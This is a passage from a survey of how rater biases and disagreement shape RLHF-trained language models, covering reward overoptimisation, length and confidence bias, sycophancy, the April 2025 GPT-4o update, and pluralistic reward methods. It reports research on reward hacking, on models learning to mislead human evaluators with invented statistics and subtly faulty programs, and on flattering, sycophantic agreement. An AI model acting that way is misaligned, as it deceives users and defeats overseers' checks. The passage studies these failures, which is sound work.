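Average accuracy can hide the effect of errors that raters share. Suppose raters pick the better answer 80% of the time when it is the longer one and 40% of the time when it is the shorter one, and each kind of pair makes up half the data. Replacing one rater with a majority vote of five raises overall accuracy from 60% to 63%, but accuracy falls from 40% to 32% on pairs where the better answer is shorter, while rising from 80% to 94% on the rest. With 25 raters, overall accuracy drops to 58%, and with very many it approaches 50%.

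The noise-resistant losses described earlier fail here too, because they keep a pair in the right order only if its error rate is below one half. Raters who seem erratic can also tend to err in one direction. For instance, the inconsistent raters Ghafouri and colleagues studied were more permissive about harm.

### How training enlarges a bias

Under the Bradley-Terry model, these percentages imply a weight for each feature. Let being better add $q$ to a response's lead in score and being longer add $\ell$. An 80% chance of winning corresponds to a lead of 1.39, and a 40% chance to a deficit of 0.41:

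$$q + \ell = 1.39, \quad q - \ell = -0.41 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad q \approx 0.49,\;\; \ell \approx 0.90$$

A reward model that fits the labels perfectly will therefore give length nearly twice the weight of quality.

Optimisation with a weak penalty then exaggerates the majority's preference. When the better answer is shorter, 60% of raters choose the worse one, and with $\beta = 0.1$ a policy that began with no preference between the two would write the worse one 98% of the time.

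The policy can also produce answers unlike any the raters saw. If longer answers earn more reward, the policy can write ones longer than any in the data, and nobody has checked whether the scores are still valid at those lengths.

### Reward overoptimisation

Overoptimisation occurs when a policy's reward keeps rising while its real quality falls. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how this develops. Collecting enough human labels would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of human raters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels, then optimised policies against these smaller models while tracking the gold model's scores.

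The gold scores rose at first and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point, the curves were close to

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \gamma d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \gamma \log d)$$

where $R$ is the gain in gold score, and $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are constants that depend on the reward model and the method. The curve for best-of-$n$, where the reward model picks one of $n$ responses, peaks at $d = \alpha/2\gamma$ and returns to the starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence. Since the divergence for best-of-$n$ is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, a reward model that worked best with 19 responses to choose from would bring no benefit at all with about 8,100. Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose this formula from results with up to 1,000 responses and then tested it with up to 60,000.

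Larger reward models and more labels raised the gold scores and reduced the later decline. With fewer than about 2,000 labels, reward models of every size were barely better than guessing. A penalty for moving away from the reference model had the same effect as stopping training early, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

It isn't obvious why the true score should fall instead of levelling off. Suppose the reward model's score is the true quality $X$ plus an independent error $Z$, both normally distributed. Choosing high scores then partly selects for lucky errors, and the real share of any gain is

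$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If errors vary as much as quality does, half the apparent improvement is real, and more optimisation never makes the outputs worse. Because the gold scores did fall, Gao, Schulman and Hilton conclude that the errors must have been of another kind. Gold scores would fall if the reward model overvalued a feature that the policy could keep adding.

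The gold model's labels contained no random error, and they were unbiased by definition because the gold model set the standard for quality. The decline therefore came from the smaller models' failure to predict the gold model's choices. Any bias the gold model had learned from InstructGPT's raters would have counted as quality, as in the earlier experiment by Gao, Alon and Metzler, so in ordinary training the raters' biases add to what these curves measure.

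In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove that, in a simplified model, the best achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of labels and $K$ is the divergence the policy may use. Once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, further optimisation mostly exploits the reward model's errors. They tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 labels. It fitted the peak gains closely, although plain $\log M$ often fitted almost as well. Taken literally, the formula implies that going from 600 to 300,000 labels raises the best achievable gain by only about 40%.

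The researchers still found the pattern after adding random errors that changed 33.6% of the labels. They did not test errors that skew in the same direction, and they too used a model in place of people.

DPO can also be overoptimised, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula above also describes how DPO's win rates, as judged by GPT-4, depend on distance from the reference model. Correcting for length in the training objective did not fix overoptimisation and may have made it worse. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length.

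### Length

Length is the easiest bias to trace from the labels to the finished model, because it can be measured by counting words. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) traces it for three datasets, using the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. In WebGPT, raters compared answers to general questions. In Stack, the preferred answer was the one with more upvotes on a technical forum. RLCD used no human preferences; its creators prompted a model to write a good response and a bad one.

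| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the preferred response was longer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and the reward model's score | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before RLHF, in tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after RLHF, in tokens | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting model, with the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
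| Win rate over the starting model, with a reward for length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |

WebGPT shows most clearly how training can enlarge a small preference that raters share. Raters chose the longer answer only slightly more often than the shorter one, possibly just because longer answers contain more information. But the reward model's scores followed length closely, and the policy's answers more than doubled in length. When the researchers compared answers of similar length from before and after training, almost all the gain in reward disappeared.

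For the last row, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that scored responses only by how close they were to a target length. Policies trained on this did about as well as policies trained on learned preferences. The win rates came from AI judges, which may favor longer responses, but such a bias cannot fully explain the result. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight responses from the starting model produced longer text than the length-only reward did (141 tokens against 118) but won only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for moving away from the reference model prevented padding and repetition, so the policy could write longer responses only by being more descriptive.

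The labels were only part of the reason the models favored longer responses. The researchers found that most pairs had hardly any effect on the reward models. The models became confident mainly on pairs where the longer response won, and most of their confident mistakes were on pairs where it lost. RLCD's results also show that a policy can become wordy without any rater's influence.

### Confident wording

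Finding a false statement in an answer takes a reader more work than noticing that the answer is long. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident tone makes raters less likely to find false statements. They first asked one group of crowd workers to give 900 texts an overall score and another group to mark ten kinds of error in the same texts. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most, and factual errors lowered it much less.

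The researchers then had models write more texts under hidden instructions to sound assertive or hesitant. They checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error to estimate the true error rate. Crowd workers missed some factual errors overall, more in the assertive texts and fewer in the hesitant ones. The workers reported more factual errors in hesitant texts than in ordinary ones, although the researchers had found fewer. The hesitant texts tended to be shorter and so contained fewer claims that could be false.

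Texts that sounded more assertive also received higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68. This could be partly because a good answer may come across as confident.

Workers' first impressions of a response seem to have affected everything else they marked. In some trials, when they saw a response written for a different prompt, they rightly called it irrelevant, but they also marked it as factually wrong more often, although the instructions told them to judge facts independently of the request. Asking about accuracy and quality separately therefore doesn't guarantee that one judgment won't affect the other.

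The evidence that RLHF makes models more assertive is limited. Hosking and colleagues found that, at the same quality score, Meta's Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command, which learned from preference scores by another method. They call the finding preliminary. The two models differ in many other ways, and two of the three researchers worked at Cohere.

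### Wrong answers that look right

If raters miss errors in persuasive text, a policy can raise its reward by becoming more persuasive without becoming more accurate. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on tasks with known answers, so they could distinguish real improvements from apparent ones.

In one task, the model read a passage of around 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The researchers trained one policy on a reward model built from people's judgements of such arguments, and another on a reward model built from general votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. In the other task, the model wrote a short program. The researchers had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they imitated a hurried reviewer by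 rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests. This reward correlated with people's verdicts (0.59) almost as well as those verdicts did with one another (0.63).

Thirty-five experienced readers and 10 computing students then judged outputs from before and after training, without being told which were which. Readers had three minutes per question and students ten minutes per program. All figures in the table are percentages except the change in approval, which is in percentage points.

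| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

Accuracy barely changed in any of the three cases. With two options, guessing would have been wrong half the time, so the readers did worse than chance after the model was trained on the first reward. They used the full three minutes both times, and the students spent slightly longer on the later programs, so reduced effort doesn't explain the result.

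The trained models invented statistics and quotations more convincingly and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote, even though those tests had not been used in training. These outputs fooled people who had no part in the training, whereas earlier work on overoptimisation mostly concerned outputs that fool the reward model but not a human reader.

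The readers had a long passage and very little time, and they were wrong on more than 40% of questions even before RLHF. Evaluators with an hour per question might not have become less accurate after RLHF. But time pressure on the original raters cannot be the whole cause, because the people whose judgements the first reward was based on had no time limit. When Wen and colleagues trained policies on the correct answers instead, accuracy rose and the policies' remaining mistakes misled people far less often.

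### Agreement with the user

Raters might also reward a model for agreeing with them. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) analyzes the helpfulness comparisons in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. The researchers fitted a statistical model to predict raters' choices from 23 features of each pair of responses. The statistical model was right on 71.3% of unseen pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter preference model. With other features held equal, raters tended to prefer the response that matched the user's beliefs.

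Agreement isn't always a fault, since some users are right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore took account of whether the user's claim deserved agreement. An AI grader scored how strongly each response endorsed the user's claim, and it matched the researchers' verdicts about 92% of the time. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often raters preferred the more agreeable response than the less agreeable one. Besides HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, it covers Community Alignment, a dataset from five countries designed to record differences in values.

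| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, on a matter of fact | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, on a moral or personal matter | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, on a moral or personal matter | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the overall preference for agreement weak and conclude that it often appears where agreement is appropriate. In HH-RLHF, the preference is much smaller when a moral claim is invalid than when it is contested. The Chatbot Arena result is more worrying, because voters favoured agreement most strongly when the user needed correcting. However, the two responses being compared usually came from different models, so some of this effect may reflect other qualities of the more agreeable model.

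Even a weak preference among raters can affect the trained model. Leaving ties aside, raters chose the more agreeable response about 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. WebGPT's raters had a weaker preference for longer responses, yet their labels were enough to produce a model that wrote more than twice as much. Bhattacharjee and colleagues themselves raise the possibility that even warranted agreement could cause problems, if the reward model learns that agreement is good but not that the user has to be right.

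*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models after each stage of training to find out when sycophancy appears. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. The Perez test measures how often a model sides with the opinions of a user who has described their beliefs, and ELEPHANT measures how readily a model validates people who ask for advice. Higher percentages mean more sycophancy.

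| Test | Model | Pretraining only | After demonstrations | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | Olmo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tulu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Perez | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Perez | Olmo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Perez | Tulu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
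| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | Olmo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tulu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in four of nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. Demonstrations had a much larger effect on the two social tests. One of the largest late increases, from 81.8% to 93.5%, came when Olmo 3 was trained with verifiable rewards, after its preference training. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choices of training text are more to blame than human preferences.

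This is good evidence that replacing the raters would not remove sycophancy. It is weaker evidence that raters don't cause it, because no person chose between the responses in Olmo 3's preference data. The demonstrations might also reflect raters' tastes indirectly, if models trained on preference labels wrote some of them. The result for Olmo 3 seems to conflict with the earlier finding that its rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after DPO. But the tests differ, and sycophancy is probably several habits that don't necessarily change together.

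Some inappropriate agreement with users arises after training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a profile of the user directly before the question, such agreement rose by about 7 percentage points on average across 14 models.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy in a released product followed a change in how OpenAI used feedback. On 25 April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered users, and OpenAI said it also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

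In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers. It did not publish a test of the ratings alone, so how much they contributed is unknown.

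A thumbs-up records that someone liked an answer when they read it. A user who is told that their business plan is brilliant may give a thumbs-up and find out months later that the plan isn't brilliant.

Human judgement also gave the only early warning. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the company's release checks included no test for sycophancy, and it went ahead with the update because automatic evaluations looked good and users in a trial seemed to like it.

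### Familiar text

Raters may also prefer wording simply because it is familiar. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this typicality bias and gives it as a reason why models produce less varied answers after preference training. The exact solution shows how that could happen. Suppose raters add a bonus to each response of $\alpha$ times the logarithm of its probability under the reference model, so that likelier text scores higher, and let $u$ be the response's score without the bonus. The best policy is then

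$$\pi_{\text{best}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{u(x,y)/\beta}$$

If people find two jokes equally funny, and the reference model writes one 60% of the time and the other 40%, the policy keeps those proportions when there is no bonus. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the exponent is 6 and the policy writes the more common joke about 92% of the time.

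Raters' liking for familiar text cannot account for all the lost variety, as the best-of-16 summaries of Kirk and colleagues showed, and the trained model still seems able to produce varied answers. Verbalized Sampling prompts the model for several responses with their probabilities, then draws one at random according to those probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares this method with a plain request for all the answers the model can give, on simple questions with many valid answers. With the same style of prompt and up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possible answers with the plain request and 87.2% when it also had to give probabilities. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model covered 92.4% and 93.8%, respectively. Asking for many answers at once may therefore matter more than asking for probabilities. Neither result shows whether raters' liking for familiar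 text caused the loss of variety.

### Changing what raters see and what they are asked

Defenders of human feedback can reply that most of these faults come from the task, not from human judgement. Wen and colleagues gave people three minutes for a passage that takes far longer to read carefully. Visitors to Chatbot Arena choose the answer they like, while crowd workers for HH-RLHF were asked to imagine that they had written the request. Bhattacharjee and colleagues think such differences help explain why the preference for agreement nearly vanishes in Community Alignment, though that dataset also has different raters and prompts.

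Developers can only correct a bias they know about. Most studies test a feature already suspected of causing bias, such as length. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, instead search for any features that distinguish preferred responses from rejected ones. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each text using only a few of many possible features, so that a person can interpret each feature. Their method also separates what raters prefer from what a dataset can reveal. For example, if paired responses never differ in humour, the labels cannot show whether raters like jokes.

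*What's In My Human Feedback?* attributes most of the predictable signal across seven datasets to a few readable features. One is that Arena users tend to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. When Movva and colleagues relabelled the harmful examples, the resulting model's safety improved by 37% with no loss of general performance.

Length is the bias that researchers have tried hardest to remove. Singhal and colleagues balanced their datasets by discarding pairs until, for any given difference in length, the longer response was as likely to lose as to win. On the Stack dataset, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.55 to −0.09, the policy's answers shrank from 257 tokens to 148, and AI judges preferred them to the standard policy's answers 57% of the time. Stack's upvotes evidently contained information about quality that the preference for length had obscured.

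The same correction failed on the other two datasets. On WebGPT, the balanced reward model was right on only 52.6% of pairs, barely better than guessing, and the researchers report no usable policy from it. On RLCD, the correlation with length fell only from 0.67 to 0.62, and the resulting policy won just 44% of the time. Subtracting a length penalty from the reward gave the same 44% win rate on RLCD and made training fail completely on WebGPT and Stack. Some long answers are better because they contain more, so removing all effect of length from the reward can also remove part of what raters rightly valued.

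Relabelling is also difficult because, as Coyne argues, whether a label needs correcting depends on its purpose. Someone who votes against a refusal on Chatbot Arena may have accurately reported what they wanted. Their vote might still need correcting if it is meant to apply the developer's safety policy, but not if it is meant to record users' wishes.

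## Training on disagreement instead of averaging it away

Suppose 60% of raters want short answers and 40% want long ones, and nobody makes a mistake. A single score trained on their pooled labels favours short answers for everyone. As in the earlier example with a 60% majority, a policy that starts with an even mix of lengths and is trained on this score with a weak penalty ($\beta = 0.1$) ends up giving short answers 98% of the time, so the raters who want long answers almost never get them.

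Varying the length at random would not help. A policy that wrote short answers 60% of the time would match people's wishes only 52% of the time ($0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4$), compared with 60% for one that always wrote short answers. To do better, a developer has to keep some record of the disagreement that pooling discards.

### What a pooled score measures

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model. Examples include the rater's taste, the instructions they followed and their momentary lapses. They prove that a reward model trained on labels affected by hidden context ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by its average chance of beating the others. The proof assumes unlimited labels spread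 evenly over all pairs.

Suppose the raters also see a padded answer, which is long and repetitive. The 60% rank the short answer first, the detailed one second and the padded one last. The 40% rank the detailed answer first, the padded one second and the short one last.

| Response | Beats short | Beats detailed | Beats padded | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
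| Detailed | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Padded | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Adding an answer that nobody ranks first has given the detailed answer the highest score instead of the short one, although 60% of people prefer the short one to either alternative. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these labels predicts that 58% of people prefer the detailed answer to the short one, when only 40% do. With $\beta = 0.1$, the policy would write the detailed answer about 95% of the time.

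*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this as a known weakness of the Borda count, which can pass over an option that beats every other one head to head. The review also mentions that an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a language model in RLHF can write an enormous range of responses, and that range shifts as training continues. The set of responses a developer compares can therefore affect which one scores highest.

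The Borda count also gives raters a reason to lie. If the 60% claimed to prefer the padded answer to the detailed one, the detailed answer's count would fall to 40% and the short answer would win with 60%.

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the example of an assistant for college applicants to illustrate a different problem. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose these users make up 80% of the total and each loses one unit of benefit when the assistant includes the information, while each of the other 20% gains ten. Including it benefits the average user by 1.2 units, but raters prefer the answer without it in 80% of comparisons, so the assistant learns to leave it out. They prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, because a label does not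 record how much the choice mattered to the rater. They also warn that serving whoever feels most strongly could be dangerous.

Random error does less harm in their theory. If hidden influences scatter the perceived value of every response in the same way, as evenly spread mistakes would, the pooled ranking matches the ranking by average benefit.

### Keeping a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that gives each response a range of possible scores instead of one. In one version, the model predicts a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and training fits them to the labels through

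$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large spread pulls the prediction towards 50%, even when the means are far apart. Another version assigns a probability to each of several fixed scores.

They tested both versions on HH-RLHF, where annotators compared responses by helpfulness in one half of the data and by harmlessness in the other. They merged the halves without giving the reward model the criterion used for each comparison. The responses themselves explained 0.89 of the variation in scores for the helpful half and 0.77 for the harmless half, but 0.53 for the merged data, so the method had detected that the criterion was missing.

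The researchers then collected responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers, and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful response above a safe one. The cautious versions in the table score a response by the bottom 1% of its range of possible scores, so it scores well only if it would score well under nearly any hidden context.

| Reward model | Training labels | Harmful response scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
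|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpful half | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmless half | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Several fixed scores | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Several fixed scores, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Storing the range improved safety only when the researchers used it cautiously. The best version then nearly halved the ordinary model's failures, but was two points less accurate. These tests covered reward models, so they don't show how much safer a trained policy would be. The disagreement also came from two sets of instructions, so it was more clearly divided than most differences between people.

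Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on disagreements between real raters, using the individual labels from MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Ordinary reward models scored the two responses in a pair almost as far apart when raters disagreed as when they agreed. For one of the team's models, trained on HelpSteer2's combined labels, the gap between the higher and lower score was 1.57 points when raters agreed, 1.34 when they strongly preferred opposite responses, and 0.86 when most called the pair a tie.

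Their own reward model also predicts a mean and a spread, but it learns from ties and from the difference between slight and strong preferences. It also assumes that a rater who likes one of two similar responses will probably like the other. To test the model, they measured how often it ranked a random pair with strong disagreement as more divisive than a random pair without it. Guessing would score 50%.

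| Reward model | Spots divided pairs, MultiPref | Spots divided pairs, HelpSteer2 | Accuracy, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, combined labels | 45.8% | 48.2% | 66.3% | 68.3% |
| Mean and spread, earlier method | 54.9% | 57.3% | 53.3% | 57.4% |
| Mean and spread, Zhang and colleagues | 61.5% | 58.2% | 66.4% | 68.4% |

The earlier method of Siththaranjan and colleagues lost more than ten points of accuracy here, while the newer one lost none. Still, its score of 58% to 62% is too low to rely on for individual pairs. A developer could use the newer method to find prompts to review, or to remove some divisive pairs before training. Zhang and colleagues did not train a policy with it.

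### Separate scores for groups

A range shows that people disagree about a response but not who holds which view. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) sorts raters into groups and trains a reward model for each. The developer chooses the number of groups. The procedure assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts their labels, retrains each model on its raters' labels, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. During reinforcement learning, each update improves the policy for whichever group currently has the lowest expected reward.

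The main experiment simulated 60 raters by prompting GPT-4 to hold one of two opposing sets of preferences. After four rounds, the procedure had sorted all 60 correctly. An ordinary reward model predicted the smaller group's choices poorly as soon as the groups were unequal. It correctly predicted 70.4% of one group's choices when the groups were equal, 48.8% when that group was outnumbered two to one, and 42.0%, well below chance, when it was outnumbered ten to one.

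The researchers then trained policies from Tulu 2, a 7-billion-parameter model. They used GPT-4 to judge the policies by each group's preferences. The table gives win rates over the untrained model for three pairs of groups.

| Groups | Judged by | One score, ten to one | One score, equal groups | MaxMin-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | Larger group | 55.1% | 56.0% | 57.5% |
| First pair | Smaller group | 45.1% | 52.0% | 60.0% |
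| Second pair | Larger group | 54.0% | 53.7% | 54.5% |
| Second pair | Smaller group | 46.0% | 54.0% | 56.0% |
| Third pair | Larger group | 56.0% | 55.9% | 57.8% |
| Third pair | Smaller group | 45.0% | 52.6% | 55.6% |

The smaller group gains 10 to 15 points over the ten-to-one models, and the larger group loses nothing. But Chakraborty and colleagues appear to have trained their own policy on equal groups, so the equal-groups column is the fairer comparison. In that column, the smaller group gains 2 to 8 points, which could be chance with only 50 test prompts.

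Their smaller experiment, with GPT-2 and film reviews, shows that the method works best when the raters' wishes are compatible. Four-fifths of the simulated raters wanted positive reviews and one-fifth wanted short ones. Training on a single score made the reviews positive but not short, while MaxMin-RLHF made them both. In the example of short and long answers, the wishes conflict. If no middle length pleases anyone, protecting the worse-off group means writing each length half the time, so only 50% of people would get what they want, compared with 60% under majority rule.

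That result would be the same if the smaller group contained 1% of raters, because the method ignores group size. A cluster of careless or malicious raters would receive the same protection as a cultural minority. Comparing the groups' rewards also requires a common scale. Preference labels fix only the differences between scores, so somebody has to choose a zero point for each group to determine which is worse off. *MPO* (2025), which proposes a rival method, also describes training on competing objectives as unstable and the need for several reward models as resource-intensive.

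### A score for each person

If the reward model also receives the rater's identity, it can learn a separate score for each person. The rater's taste is then no longer hidden, and everyone in the example could get the length they want.

The evidence for training on disagreement remains thin. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which modelling individual raters recovered minority views that majority voting had lost. Zhang and colleagues object that research on personal reward models has relied on simulated disagreement, in which the researchers decided what people would disagree about and how often.

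The number of labels needed is another obstacle. By the earlier calculation, it takes about 100 error-free labels to show that someone who picks short answers 60% of the time isn't choosing short and long answers equally often. MultiPref has about 180 labels per rater, but a new user has none. A developer can use labels from people who seem similar, which means relying on groups again, or ask the user what they prefer.

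### Weighting raters by their reliability

Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), a two-part method from Huang, Zong and colleagues' *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026), takes nearly the opposite approach. It assumes that each pair has one true preference, which may be a tie, and that raters differ in how well they report it.

The procedure estimates each rater's reliability from a table of how often they answer A, B or tie for each possible true answer. It uses the current tables to estimate the true answer for each pair, uses those estimates to update the tables, and repeats. A rater's reliability is their average chance of being right across the three possible true answers. Training excludes pairs whose estimated true answer is a tie.

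The other part weights each remaining pair by how far reliable raters agree on it. If $P$ is the share of the reliability-weighted vote for one response, then

$$s = 1 + P\log_2 P + (1-P)\log_2(1-P), \qquad \text{weight} = \tfrac12\big(\tanh(s/\lambda) + 1\big)$$

where $\lambda$ is a setting that controls how steeply the weight rises with agreement. A unanimous vote gives $s = 1$. With $\lambda = 1$, its weight is 0.88. A vote of three to two among equally reliable raters has a weight of 0.51, so a unanimous pair counts about 1.7 times as much.

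Huang and colleagues, who presented RGPO at the ICML conference in 2026, added it to DPO and two related methods. They trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and measured win rates against versions of GPT-4. Adding RGPO to DPO on MultiPref raised Llama 3's length-corrected win rate from 35.6% to 38.3% on one benchmark, and its win rate from 43.7% to 46.6% on another. Across all 36 comparisons, 15 gains were statistically significant and four scores fell slightly. Ten of the 15 came with SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model, which did very poorly on HelpSteer2 without RGPO. In the worst case, SimPO alone cut Llama's win rate on the second benchmark from 36.9% to 6.1%, and adding RGPO brought it back only to 26.1%.

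Most of the benefit came from estimating reliability. Weighting pairs by agreement without that step did about as well as plain DPO. The estimates also raised the share of pairs classed as ties from 12% to 29% on MultiPref, so some of the gain could come from discarding doubtful pairs. Discarding them probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because removing the pairs on which raters had reported least confidence helped less.

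Some of the reliability scores are doubtful. The lowest ones on MultiPref mostly belonged to people who had labelled very few pairs. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters, so the researchers treated each position in the list of labels as a person. Labels in some positions were more generous than in others, but the gains on HelpSteer2 can't show that the method found unreliable people.

Assuming one true preference causes more trouble when people want different things. If people judged every pair by length, with 60% preferring short answers and 40% preferring long ones, the estimates would settle on short answers as correct and give the 40% a reliability close to zero. The weighted vote would then look almost unanimous, and a pair that divided people 60 to 40 would receive nearly full weight. Huang and colleagues say that the "true" preference is a statistical summary and need not be the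 only correct answer, but the calculation still counts consistent dissent as unreliability.

### Which disagreements to keep in the data

A simpler choice is whether to train on contested pairs at all. In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) built four training sets of 2,000 pairs from the summary comparisons of Stiennon and colleagues, using only pairs with several labels. One set had the highest agreement, one had the lowest, one had a spread of agreement similar to the full dataset's, and one was drawn at random.

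A 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on the spread of agreement levels was the most accurate on unseen pairs. The set with the lowest agreement did worst, as one would expect when its majority labels are close to coin tosses. The sets also taught different things. The researchers compared the reward models' scores with experts' ratings of news summaries:

| Training set | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
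|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Range of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

The figures are rank correlations, where 1 is a perfect match. Gooding and Mansoor suggest that raters agree when one summary is plainly better, and that a reward model can learn to spot such cases from superficial features but learns finer distinctions from closer pairs. The mixed set improved coherence and relevance but reduced factual consistency, while the random set wasn't weak on any measure. Since the random set was also similar in composition to the mixed one, the results mostly suggest that developers shouldn't filter for high agreement. Policies trained with the mixed set also scored best on ROUGE, but Stiennon and colleagues had found this word-overlap measure unreliable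 for such models.

Ali and colleagues compared ways of handling disagreement in a more divisive setting. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses to prompts about gender. An average of three people rated each of the 1,761 responses on five-point scales for qualities such as toxicity, and their ratings differed about 85% of the time. The researchers then used DPO to train seven models on different versions of the toxicity ratings, and used GPT-4o-mini to score the results.

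| Ratings used in training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating | −0.229 |
| Majority rating | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only responses with full agreement | −0.039 |

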